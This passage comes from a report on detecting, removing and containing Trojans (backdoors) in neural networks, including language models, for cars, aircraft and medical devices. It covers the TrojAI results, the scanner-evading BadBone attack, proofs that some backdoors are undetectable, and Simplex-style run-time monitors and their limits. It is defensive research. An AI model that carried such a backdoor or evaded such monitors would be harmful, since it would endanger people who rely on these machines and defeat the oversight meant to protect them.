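where w and b are numbers learned from the reference models. One difficulty is that the order of the neurons in a layer is arbitrary. Swapping two neurons, along with their connections, changes where the weights appear in the file but not what the network does. Researchers get around this by sorting the weights first or by using summary figures that don't depend on their order.

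Weight analysis works best when the network is barely large enough for its task. Training then uses nearly all the weights for that task, so a Trojan disturbs weights the task depends on. A much larger network has spare capacity, and the Trojan's effect can spread thinly over many weights. If the supplier fine-tuned a public model, the defender can subtract the public weights and examine only the supplier's changes. A bill of materials that names the original model would help the defender identify which weights to subtract.

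### TrojAI's hidden test sets

TrojAI's test team produced 19,264 trained networks for the programme's rounds, about half of them with Trojans. They ranged from networks with a few small layers to language models with up to 9 billion weights. In each round, the teams received some labelled networks for practice. The organisers kept a test set on their own computers and, in most rounds, a second hidden set called the holdout. Teams had to submit their detectors as self-contained programs, which ran without internet access, so no team could examine the test networks by hand.

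The main score was the AUC, the area under a curve that plots the rate of correct detections against the rate of false alarms. It equals the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen Trojaned model a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing scores 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking scores 1. The table shows the results of one team's weight analysis. The average file sizes are calculated from the programme's totals.

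| Task of the networks | AUC | Average size of a network |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting malicious PDF files | 0.99 | 0.2 MB |
| Detecting objects in images | 0.75 | 300 MB |
| Controlling an agent in a simple game (reinforcement learning) | 0.99 | 0.3 MB |
| Answering questions about a text | 0.95 | 570 MB |
| Controlling an agent in a varied version of the game | 0.95 | 70 MB |
| Detecting malicious Android apps | 0.99 | 8 MB |
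| Detecting the network traffic of hijacked computers | 0.72 | 60 MB |

The reinforcement learning results are encouraging for autonomous vehicles, but the agents moved around a game world and some of their networks were tiny. The Trojan detector was much weaker on object-detection networks, which are closer to a car's perception system. Network size doesn't fully explain this weakness, because the question-answering networks were larger still. Reese and colleagues did find that Trojan detection got worse as networks grew when the data set and trigger type were held fixed, but they warn that other differences between the networks may have contributed.

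A second team's weight analysis scored 0.68 on image classification. When the team also measured how the weights reacted to images with possible triggers, the score rose to 0.90. In the 2023 object detection round, the same addition scored 0.51, no better than guessing. The team reached 0.76 in that round by studying which objects the network confused with one another.

Trigger inversion takes much more computing power, but Reese and colleagues call it arguably the most successful approach in the competition, especially as the models grew.

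The AUC measures only how well a detector ranks models, but a buyer also needs to know how far to trust the probabilities it gives. The programme measured this with cross-entropy, which penalises confident mistakes most heavily. Lower scores are better, and a detector that answered "50%" for every model would score 0.69. The weight analysis in the table did only slightly better for object detection, at 0.64. For network traffic it scored 0.97, so a buyer who trusted its probabilities would have done worse than one who assumed 50% for every model.

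### Detectors that fit the test too closely

Teams could submit a new version of a detector about every 12 hours. By keeping the changes that raised its score, a team could gradually adapt a detector to a test set it had never seen, so the organisers used the holdout to check for this. Combining several detectors improved results on the test set, but the benefit on the holdout varied. Combinations of detectors from different teams did better than combinations from a single team.

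Reese and colleagues report that many detectors still worked on new network designs and new source data, but were extremely sensitive to how the network had been trained, how accurate it was and what kind of trigger it had. An attacker controls most of these. The teams in the first reinforcement learning round also had 238 labelled practice networks of the right kind, which a carmaker rarely has.

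Detectors also transferred poorly between fields. A method developed for images often failed on text, and teams had to do substantial work to adapt it. A scanner's good result on road signs is therefore weak evidence that it will work on a controller or a medical language model.

Later rounds provided fewer practice networks, sometimes only one clean network and one with a Trojan, and most teams adapted. One of the most successful methods for such cases trains several new "student" networks to imitate the suspect network. If the suspect network contains a Trojan, the students tend to differ from it in measurable ways.

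### Natural Trojans and false alarms

A scanner can find a trigger that nobody planted. *Pick your Poison* reports that Neural Cleanse found almost perfectly effective triggers for classes that no attacker had poisoned. For one network that recognised small pictures, the recovered trigger for "airplane" looked like an aeroplane, because adding an aeroplane to a picture makes the network label the picture "airplane".

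Other natural Trojans are more worrying because the trigger has little to do with the right answer, as when a network relies on grass to recognise cows. False alarms were a major problem throughout TrojAI. To reduce them, the test team made its networks as accurate and as resistant to adversarial examples as was reasonable, and set aside those that weren't accurate enough. Commercial networks don't necessarily meet these conditions, so a scanner may raise more false alarms on them than in the competition.

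*Pick your Poison* suggests a way to separate the two kinds of weakness. The defender repairs a copy of the network, using one of the removal methods described below, and then looks for a trigger that fools the original but not the repaired copy. Such a trigger should exist if a Trojan was planted, while a natural weakness will often remain in both. The comparison works only if the repair removes the Trojan.

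It also helps if a person can recognise the recovered trigger. For a 2024 competition, researchers in the TrojAI programme used an image generator to make recovered triggers look more natural. The competition surveyed 100 people, who viewed each entrant's recovered triggers and tried to pick the real trigger from eight options. Using this team's images, 92% identified a clownfish and 85% a fork, but only 3% identified an apple, below the 12.5% expected from guessing.

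A natural Trojan is a false alarm only for someone looking for a culprit. The carmaker has to fix the weakness whatever its origin.

### Why language models are harder to scan

A scanner searching for an image trigger can adjust the colours a little at a time and check whether the network's answer moves in the right direction. There are no such intermediate steps between words. A three-word trigger from a vocabulary of 50,000 has 50,000³, or about 1.25 × 10^14, possibilities, which would take about 4,000 years to try at 1,000 a second. Smarter searches can narrow this down, but a trigger can also be a whole topic, such as computer science, with no fixed wording to find.

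Reese and colleagues call large language models a "security crisis" and say that subtle new attacks make traditional detection obsolete and computationally infeasible. Yet in one of the programme's own rounds on language models, four teams scored a perfect AUC of 1.0. That test set contained only 12 models, and the triggers were easy to expose. For example, a model whose trigger was "mercury laboratory thermometer" would complete the phrase when given the first word.

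The same four detectors were less reliable on models whose Trojans worked less often, and in the worst case performance fell roughly to the level of guessing. On smaller question-answering models, weaker Trojans lowered the typical detector's AUC only slightly, by less than 0.05. The programme's conclusion may therefore be too sweeping for simple triggers in small models. But the perfect scores are weak evidence about detection in commercial language models, many of which are far larger than any that TrojAI tested.

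### What six defences made of BadBone

Attackers can also design a Trojan to evade known scanners. *BadBone* (Yang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) attacks general vision networks that customers adapt to their own tasks. The customer adapts the network by learning a "visual prompt", such as a border of coloured pixels added to every picture, without changing the network's weights. BadBone puts the Trojan in the network itself, whereas BAPLe, the medical attack described earlier, put it in the prompt. BadBone's Trojan works only when the picture has both a prompt and the trigger. On one network, the attack succeeded 98.66% of the time with a prompt, but without one the trigger had no more effect than on a clean network.

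The researchers tried three detection methods on six Trojaned networks that classified small pictures into ten categories. They also tried three removal methods on some or all of these networks.

| Defence | Approach | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | Trigger inversion | Missed all six; the highest anomaly index was 1.45 |
| ABS | Stimulates individual neurons, then inverts the trigger | Missed all six |
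| MNTD | Learns from reference models | Flagged two with near certainty, mostly missed the other four |
| NAD | Fine-tuning guided by a second network | In one network, the attack still worked 99% of the time and accuracy fell from 91% to 82% |
| CLP | Pruning | Stopped the attack, but accuracy fell from 78% to 52% |
| D-BR | Unlearning suspicious examples | Did not stop the attack, and accuracy fell from 78% to 14% |

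Yang and colleagues call these defences largely ineffective. That is fair for five of them, but MNTD succeeded on two networks, which shows that the Trojan sometimes leaves a trace in a model's behaviour. The attack also works only if the attacker knows roughly what the customer will use the network for and the customer follows the supplier's instructions for matching categories.

The Trojan lowered one network's accuracy on its original task from 76% to 72%, which a careful buyer could notice. But with a prompt, the network was 91% accurate on the customer's task, compared with 52% for the clean version, because the attacker had already trained it on similar pictures. A customer who tested both versions would probably have chosen the one with the Trojan.

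### A proof that some Trojans are undetectable

A scanner that catches every Trojan may be impossible. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved two results about this. In simplified form, a Trojan is undetectable if every test D that runs in a reasonable time satisfies

|P(D flags the Trojaned model) − P(D flags the clean model)| ≤ ε,

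where ε is so small that nobody could make use of the difference. Both results rest on standard assumptions in cryptography, namely that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any practical computer.

The first result applies to any model, but only when testers can do no more than submit inputs and see the answers. The attacker builds a check for a digital signature into the model. An input activates the Trojan only if it contains a valid signature, and producing one requires the attacker's private key. Finding the trigger by experiment is therefore as hard as forging a signature. Someone who can read the model's structure might still notice the check.

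The second result holds even when testers can see everything, including the architecture, weights and training data. It applies only to particular algorithms that learn from randomly chosen features of the input, not to the deep networks that recognise road signs. The attacker follows the agreed algorithm, uses the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues present this as a proof of concept.

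These results leave defenders several options. Many Trojans, including most of those that TrojAI planted, come from poisoned data and have no cryptographic protection. The title of *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) reflects this distinction. A customer can also block the second attack by choosing the random numbers itself and auditing the training, for instance with the verifiable training described earlier. A signature requires exact digital values, so it would be hard to deliver through a moving camera, as ImpNet's bit pattern would be.

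### What a positive scan means

Suppose 1 model in 1,000 contains a Trojan, and a scanner flags 90% of Trojaned models and 5% of clean ones. The chance that a flagged model really contains a Trojan is

(b × d) / (b × d + (1 − b) × f) = (0.001 × 0.90) / (0.001 × 0.90 + 0.999 × 0.05) ≈ 1.8%,

where b is the share of models with a Trojan, d the share of those that the scanner flags, and f the share of clean models that it flags. The table applies this to 100,000 models. It adds a weaker scanner with an AUC of 0.75, the figure for object detection, and assumes that suspicion scores follow bell curves of equal width.

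| | Scanner with an AUC of 0.98 | Scanner with an AUC of 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Trojaned models flagged, out of 100 | 90 | 24 |
| Clean models flagged, out of 99,900 | 4,995 | 4,995 |
| Share of flagged models that contain a Trojan | 1.8% | 0.5% |
| The same share if half of all models contain a Trojan | 95% | 83% |

The last row uses a mix of models like that in the TrojAI competition, where about half contained Trojans. A scanner whose alarms were nearly always correct in the competition would raise almost only false alarms on a website where Trojans are rare. Nobody knows the true rate for the models that manufacturers buy, so 1 in 1,000 is only an illustration.

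A carmaker shouldn't reject a supplier over one positive scan, but it shouldn't ignore the result either, since the scan has raised the probability of a Trojan 18-fold. If a second scanner with the same error rates also flags the model, the probability rises to about 24%, provided that the two scanners make independent mistakes. They might not, because a natural Trojan could set off both. Putting a physical copy of the recovered trigger in front of a real camera would show whether the weakness is dangerous, even if nobody planted it.

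With the better scanner, a negative result lowers the chance of a Trojan from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 9,500, assuming the attacker hasn't prepared for the scanner. But anyone can download Neural Cleanse and adjust a Trojan until the scan misses it, and a negative result is then very weak evidence that the model is clean.

### Removing a Trojan

A buyer that can't replace a suspicious model may try to repair it. Fine-tuning on clean data may stop the network from responding to the trigger, but in the results described earlier, only some Trojans in language models faded, while others survived several stages of clean training.

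Pruning removes neurons that seem unnecessary for ordinary inputs. This approach is reasonable if some neurons respond only to the trigger, as in Gu and colleagues' traffic-sign network. If the neurons that respond to the trigger also help with the normal task, removing them lowers accuracy, as pruning with CLP did in the BadBone experiments.

Unlearning uses the trigger that a scanner has recovered. The defender adds it to clean images, keeps the correct labels and trains the network to minimise

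Σ ℓ(F(x), y) + Σ ℓ(F(T̂(x)), y),

where T̂(x) is the image x with the recovered trigger. This is the attacker's formula with the target replaced by the correct answer y. It works only as well as the recovered trigger matches the real one. In *Quantization Backdoors*, most of the recovered triggers failed to capture the real trigger's characteristics.

TrojAI measured removal with a score called Fidelity:

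Fidelity = (a₀ − a₁) / a₀ × c₁ / c₀.

Here a₀ and a₁ are the attack success rates before and after the repair, and c₀ and c₁ are the clean accuracies. Complete removal with no loss of accuracy scores 1. CLP kept only 67% of the network's accuracy in the BadBone experiment, so it could score at most 0.67, even if it had removed the Trojan. NAD scored about zero on the network in the table, because the attack worked as well as before.

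In a late-2024 snapshot of TrojAI's removal round for language models, the best of seven entries scored 0.52, and the organisers' example program scored 0.45. After two entries' changes, the models scored only about 25% and 23% on a general knowledge test with four options per question, roughly what guessing would achieve. After the least damaging entries' changes, they still scored about 59%.

Reese and colleagues call complete removal an unsolved scientific problem. They consider two methods promising, including Selective Amnesia, which makes a network forget its task and then relearn it. But no current method can guarantee complete removal. The organisers could calculate Fidelity because they had the triggers. A buyer doesn't have them, so it can measure the lost accuracy but not whether the attack still works. The model may also contain a second Trojan with a different trigger. TrojAI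 planted up to four Trojans in some of its image networks.

A theoretical alternative is to remove a Trojan without finding it first. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* cites a 2025 paper on this by Goldwasser and others, *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*. If such methods become practical for large networks, they could help even against Trojans that no scan can detect.

For now, a manufacturer with trustworthy data and enough computing power would do better to train a new network from random starting weights than to repair a suspicious one. Both change the weights, so the manufacturer has to repeat its safety tests. For a medical device or an aircraft, it may also have to show the regulator that the changed network performs as well as the old one.

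## Limiting what a Trojan can do in operation

Suppose a driving network contains a Trojan despite passing every scan and carrying a valid signature. When the trigger appears, the network commands the car to accelerate towards a stationary lorry. A separate program can still prevent the crash if it measures the distance to the lorry and can apply the brakes. This works even if the program can't recognise the trigger and its designers don't know that the Trojan exists.

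### A simple controller that can overrule a complex one

Engineers call this method run-time assurance. Its best-known form, the Simplex architecture, has four parts:

1. A complex controller, such as a neural network, normally runs the machine.
2. A safety monitor checks whether the machine is about to leave safe limits.
3. A backup controller does one simple thing, such as braking in lane, and is simple enough for engineers to verify thoroughly.
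4. A switch passes the complex controller's commands to the actuators until the monitor selects the backup.

Engineers first used Simplex to try out new controllers and update them safely on running systems, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025). *Certified Control* (2021) describes a related arrangement in the Boeing 777, where a second controller, based on the simpler control laws of the 747, keeps the aircraft within the older design's flight envelope.

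The method suits defence against Trojans because it makes no assumptions about how the complex controller works. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) points out that a verified safety mechanism protects the machine whatever the main controller commands, and that engineers don't have to verify the mechanism again when they change that controller. The guarantee depends on an accurate model of the machine.

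### When the monitor has to brake

A car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles per hour hasn't crashed yet, but no controller can save it. Hobbs and colleagues use this example to show that the monitor must act while the backup controller can still prevent a crash.

For a car approaching a stationary object, the monitor has to take over when the distance falls to

D = vτ + ½aτ² + (v + aτ)² / (2b).

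Here v is the car's speed, τ is the delay before the brakes work fully, a is the strongest acceleration the network could command during that delay, and b is the deceleration under braking. The first two terms give the distance covered during the delay, and the last gives the braking distance. The monitor has to allow for acceleration during the delay because a Trojan might accelerate the car towards an obstacle, which an uncompromised controller would rarely do.

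The table uses illustrative values of 0.3 seconds for the delay, 3 m/s² for acceleration, and 6 m/s² for braking on a dry road or 3 m/s² on a wet one.

| Speed | Takeover distance, dry road | Takeover distance, wet road |
|---|---|---|
| 36 km/h | 13 m | 23 m |
| 72 km/h | 43 m | 79 m |
| 108 km/h | 89 m | 168 m |

If the monitor assumes a dry road when the road is wet, a car at 72 km/h will hit the lorry at about 53 km/h. If the monitor always assumes a wet road, it will interrupt many gentle stops. The designers must therefore either estimate grip reliably or accept needless braking.

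### Results from aviation

ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), also known as F3269-21, is an aviation standard for run-time assurance. It was written with drones in mind, though it may also suit parts of crewed aircraft. The complex controller can be a neural network, or a bought-in product whose source code the manufacturer has never seen. The monitor, switch and backup must meet the level of assurance set by a safety assessment.

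The standard also aims to let manufacturers upgrade the complex controller after certification with fewer new approvals. This saves time and money, but a network with a Trojan could then reach the aircraft after fewer checks. Safety would then depend more on the monitor.

The best evidence from real flights comes from the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on F-16 fighters. In May 2016, a student pilot passed out during a tight turn over Arizona. Hobbs and colleagues report that the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds. Auto GCAS then levelled the wings and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

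The US Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* reports 12 saves and 13 pilots, perhaps because the company updated its page later. Weber's *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (2024) attributes 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to flying a working aircraft into the ground. The laboratory says the system can prevent 98% of such deaths.

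These figures, which come from the system's developers, show that an automatic backup can rescue an aircraft that receives a dangerous command or none at all. But the pilots weren't trying to defeat the backup. A Trojan's author could study the limits and look for harmful commands within them.

There is also some evidence from simulations of neural controllers. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) used neural networks to control groups of F-16s. The networks occasionally gave unsafe commands, but the checks provably prevented collisions. In this version, even the backup can be an unverified network, because the system checks its commands during operation. Only the checking program then has to be free of Trojans, so a manufacturer should write and build it separately from the networks.

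### What a monitor cannot stop

A monitor that receives false data may fail to act, or act when it shouldn't, as MCAS did on the Boeing 737 MAX. ASTM's standard therefore includes an "input manager", which checks whether independent measurements fit together. If the reported distance to a lorry jumps from 40 to 90 metres in a tenth of a second, the input manager can reject it. But a Trojan in the radar could add 50 metres to every reading, and the distance would still shrink at the right rate. A second type of sensor could expose the error, as long as its data don't pass through the same malicious software.

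The backup also needs a safe state to aim for. A car can usually stop, although stopping in a tunnel or a fast lane is dangerous. An aeroplane may be able to circle at a safe height. Suspending insulin protects a patient from low glucose, but somebody with type 1 diabetes can't go without insulin for long. A network that reads X-rays has no physical limit to monitor, because no simple formula shows whether a patient has pneumonia.

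Some harmful actions stay inside the permitted range. The braking monitor won't stop a car from running a stop sign if the road ahead is empty. A limit of 2 units of insulin an hour would allow 16 units over an eight-hour night, even if the patient needed only 6. A limit on the total would help, but a stricter limit also blocks some doses that patients need. Auto GCAS involves a similar trade-off. The US Air Force's Air Combat Command says the system should activate only when required to prevent a ground collision, so it doesn't restrict anything else the main controller does.

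An attacker may also want the backup to take over. If a Trojan makes every bus in a city attempt something unsafe at 8 a.m., the monitors will prevent crashes by stopping the buses, but the city will lose its bus service.

Designers must decide when the complex controller gets control back. In the original Simplex, it never does. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that retrains a neural controller to behave more safely and lets it resume control. One of the test cases was an artificial pancreas. This approach is sensible for unintentional errors, but a network with a Trojan could misbehave again if the trigger is still present. Keeping the backup in control until somebody has investigated is safer, although the system performs less well in the meantime.

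Hobbs and colleagues warn that run-time assurance adds cost, complexity, parts that can fail and new places to attack. They advise against it when a simple controller could do the whole job.

### Why three copies can fail together

Critical machines often have redundant channels, meaning several computers that do the same job. If each fails with probability p, and the failures are independent, all n fail together with probability

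pⁿ.

With p = 1 in 1,000 and three channels, this is one in a billion. But if every channel runs the same network with the same Trojan, the trigger affects all of them. Engineers call this a common-mode failure. If c is the probability that the trigger is present, and the payload always works, the chance that all channels fail is

c + (1 − c)pⁿ.

| Situation | c | Chance that all three channels fail |
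|---|---|---|
| No Trojan | 0 | 1 in 1 billion |
| Trigger appears by chance in one input per million | 1 in 1 million | about 1 in 1 million |
| Attacker presents the trigger | 1 | certain |

A majority vote among three channels doesn't help if they share the same Trojan, because they agree on the wrong answer. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes that ordinary redundancy remains vulnerable to such shared faults in learned components, which is a reason to use different algorithms or sensors.

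### Knight and Leveson's experiment

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether using programs from different developers restores independence. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification, without discussing the work with one another. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. After each program had passed 200 acceptance tests, all 27 ran on the same million test cases.

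Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst gave correct results in 99% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 tests, about ten times the 126 or so expected from their individual failure rates if failures were independent. In two tests, eight programs failed at once.

The programmers had made similar mistakes. Four of them assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles always gives the same result as comparing the angles, which isn't true when a computer rounds the numbers. Programs from different universities also had failures in common. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so people who never meet can get them wrong in the same way.

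Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI agents. Two or more programs failed together in 429 tests, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three, and about two-thirds of the possible groups never failed.

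Neither experiment involved Trojans, so the results don't transfer directly to sabotage. Honest programmers can make the same mistakes on difficult geometry problems, but two unrelated attackers are unlikely to choose the same sticker as a trigger. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020) therefore recommends a majority vote among models from suppliers that don't collude.

Suppose that each of three suppliers has a 1% chance of delivering a network with a Trojan. If these chances are independent, the probability that at least two of the networks contain a Trojan is about 0.03%, and the triggers will probably differ. If all three suppliers start from the same public model, and that model has a 1% chance of containing a Trojan that survives their training, there is a 1% chance that all three networks contain the same Trojan. A carmaker should therefore check where its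 suppliers get their data, base models, compilers and chips before paying for three networks.

Even one Trojan weakens a majority vote among three networks. If three clean networks are each right 95% of the time, independently of one another, their vote is right about 99.3% of the time. If a trigger controls one network, the other two must both be right, which happens only about 90% of the time.

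Comparing two channels can reveal a disagreement but not which channel is wrong. The systems that Knight and Leveson describe had a safe response to disagreement. On the Airbus A310, the flap controls disconnected if two different programs continued to disagree, and the aircraft could still land. On Swedish railways, a disagreement turned the signals red.

### Filtering suspicious inputs

A manufacturer can also try to catch the trigger before the network acts on it. Some filters reject suspicious inputs. STRIP, for example, blends an image with several others and compares the network's outputs. Blending usually changes the output for an ordinary road sign, but a strong trigger may produce the same output each time. Other filters change the input, perhaps by blurring it, to try to destroy the trigger. Blurring takes little computation, but can also remove details that a car needs to recognise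 distant signs. A more elaborate method rebuilds each image with an image generator, which *Kill it with FIRE* (2026) describes as needing comparatively heavy computation.

In the TrojAI programme, one team's filter compared the network's internal activity on each new image with its activity on 300 clean reference images. The filter could either reject the image or correct the activity so that the network gave the right answer. Reese and colleagues compared both versions with weight pruning, which removes individual weights instead of whole neurons.

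| Defence | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy, networks with a Trojan | Clean accuracy, clean networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight pruning | 24% | 71% | 51% |
| Rejecting images | 20% | 84% | 91% |
| Correcting the activity | 7% | 96% | 98% |

Correction clearly did best, but the test conditions favoured it. The team trained the filter on 288 street-sign networks, half of which contained known Trojans triggered by small patches. Few carmakers have such a collection, and a real attacker might use a different kind of trigger. In a separate test, taking the reference images from another field raised the attack success rate from 18% to 29%.

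Filters that look for a fixed pattern are less effective against triggers that change with every image, according to *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025). *SoK* (2025), a review of how researchers test defences, found that several defences performed much worse than published claims suggested when tested on harder data and against attacks designed to evade them.

False alarms are another problem. If a camera takes 30 images a second and the filter wrongly rejects 1% of them, it will reject 18 clean images a minute. A car can ignore an occasional missing image, but it needs a safe response when the filter rejects many in a row. If the car responds by stopping, an attacker can stop it by repeatedly setting off the filter.

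### Staged updates and rollback

A manufacturer can limit the damage from a malicious update by sending it to a few machines first. Suppose it has 500,000 cars and updates 1% on the first day, another 9% after a week and the rest after three weeks. A payload that acts in the first few days can affect only 5,000 cars. Updating in stages won't reveal a Trojan set to activate the following year.

This schedule also delays security patches, so the average car waits about 20 days for a fix. Attackers can compare the new software with the old to find the flaw, then exploit it in cars still waiting for the patch. The manufacturer can release urgent fixes faster, but an intruder who controls the update system could label a malicious update as urgent. A second team should therefore have to approve every urgent release.

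Rollback means returning to an earlier software version after an update causes trouble. The machine needs enough storage for two versions, and the older one must still work with the machine's other parts. Rollback conflicts with the rule that devices should refuse old software with known flaws. One solution is for the manufacturer to sign a limited permission to reinstall a particular version. Reinstalling it brings back any flaws in that version, and removes the Trojan only if the Trojan arrived with the new update.

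### Disconnection, overrides and logs

Cutting a machine's remote connection, as Ruter plans to make possible on its buses, prevents an attacker from sending a trigger or a new payload through it. But the operator also loses remote diagnostics and automatic updates, so a technician may have to visit every machine to install a security patch. Disconnecting the machine also does not stop a Trojan triggered by a date or a sticker.

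A local override lets a person at the scene stop the machine or take control of it. The override must bypass the software it overrules, because a stop button that only sends a request to a network with a Trojan may do nothing. An override requires extra hardware and training, and it creates a risk of misuse. A passenger might stop a driverless taxi in a dangerous place, or a tired nurse might switch off a pump that is working correctly.

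After a Trojan causes an accident, logs can help prevent another. A useful log contains the sensor data, the network's output, the exact software version and every intervention by the monitor. Investigators can then run the recorded images through the same network on the same type of chip. If the network misreads a stop sign again, for example, they can cover parts of the image until the output changes, which shows them the sticker that caused the error. That sticker is a sample of the trigger, which a scanner would otherwise have to search for, and they can use it to test the rest of the fleet.

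Storing everything is impractical because uncompressed colour video at 1,920 by 1,080 pixels and 30 images a second takes up about 11 gigabytes a minute, and compression could alter the details that set off the Trojan. A car could instead keep the last 30 seconds in temporary memory and save them after a crash or an intervention by the monitor, but this would miss a payload that caused neither. The log should be on a separate device that the driving software can add to but not erase. The log's owner also needs rules on access, because the recordings may show patients, passengers or people in the street.
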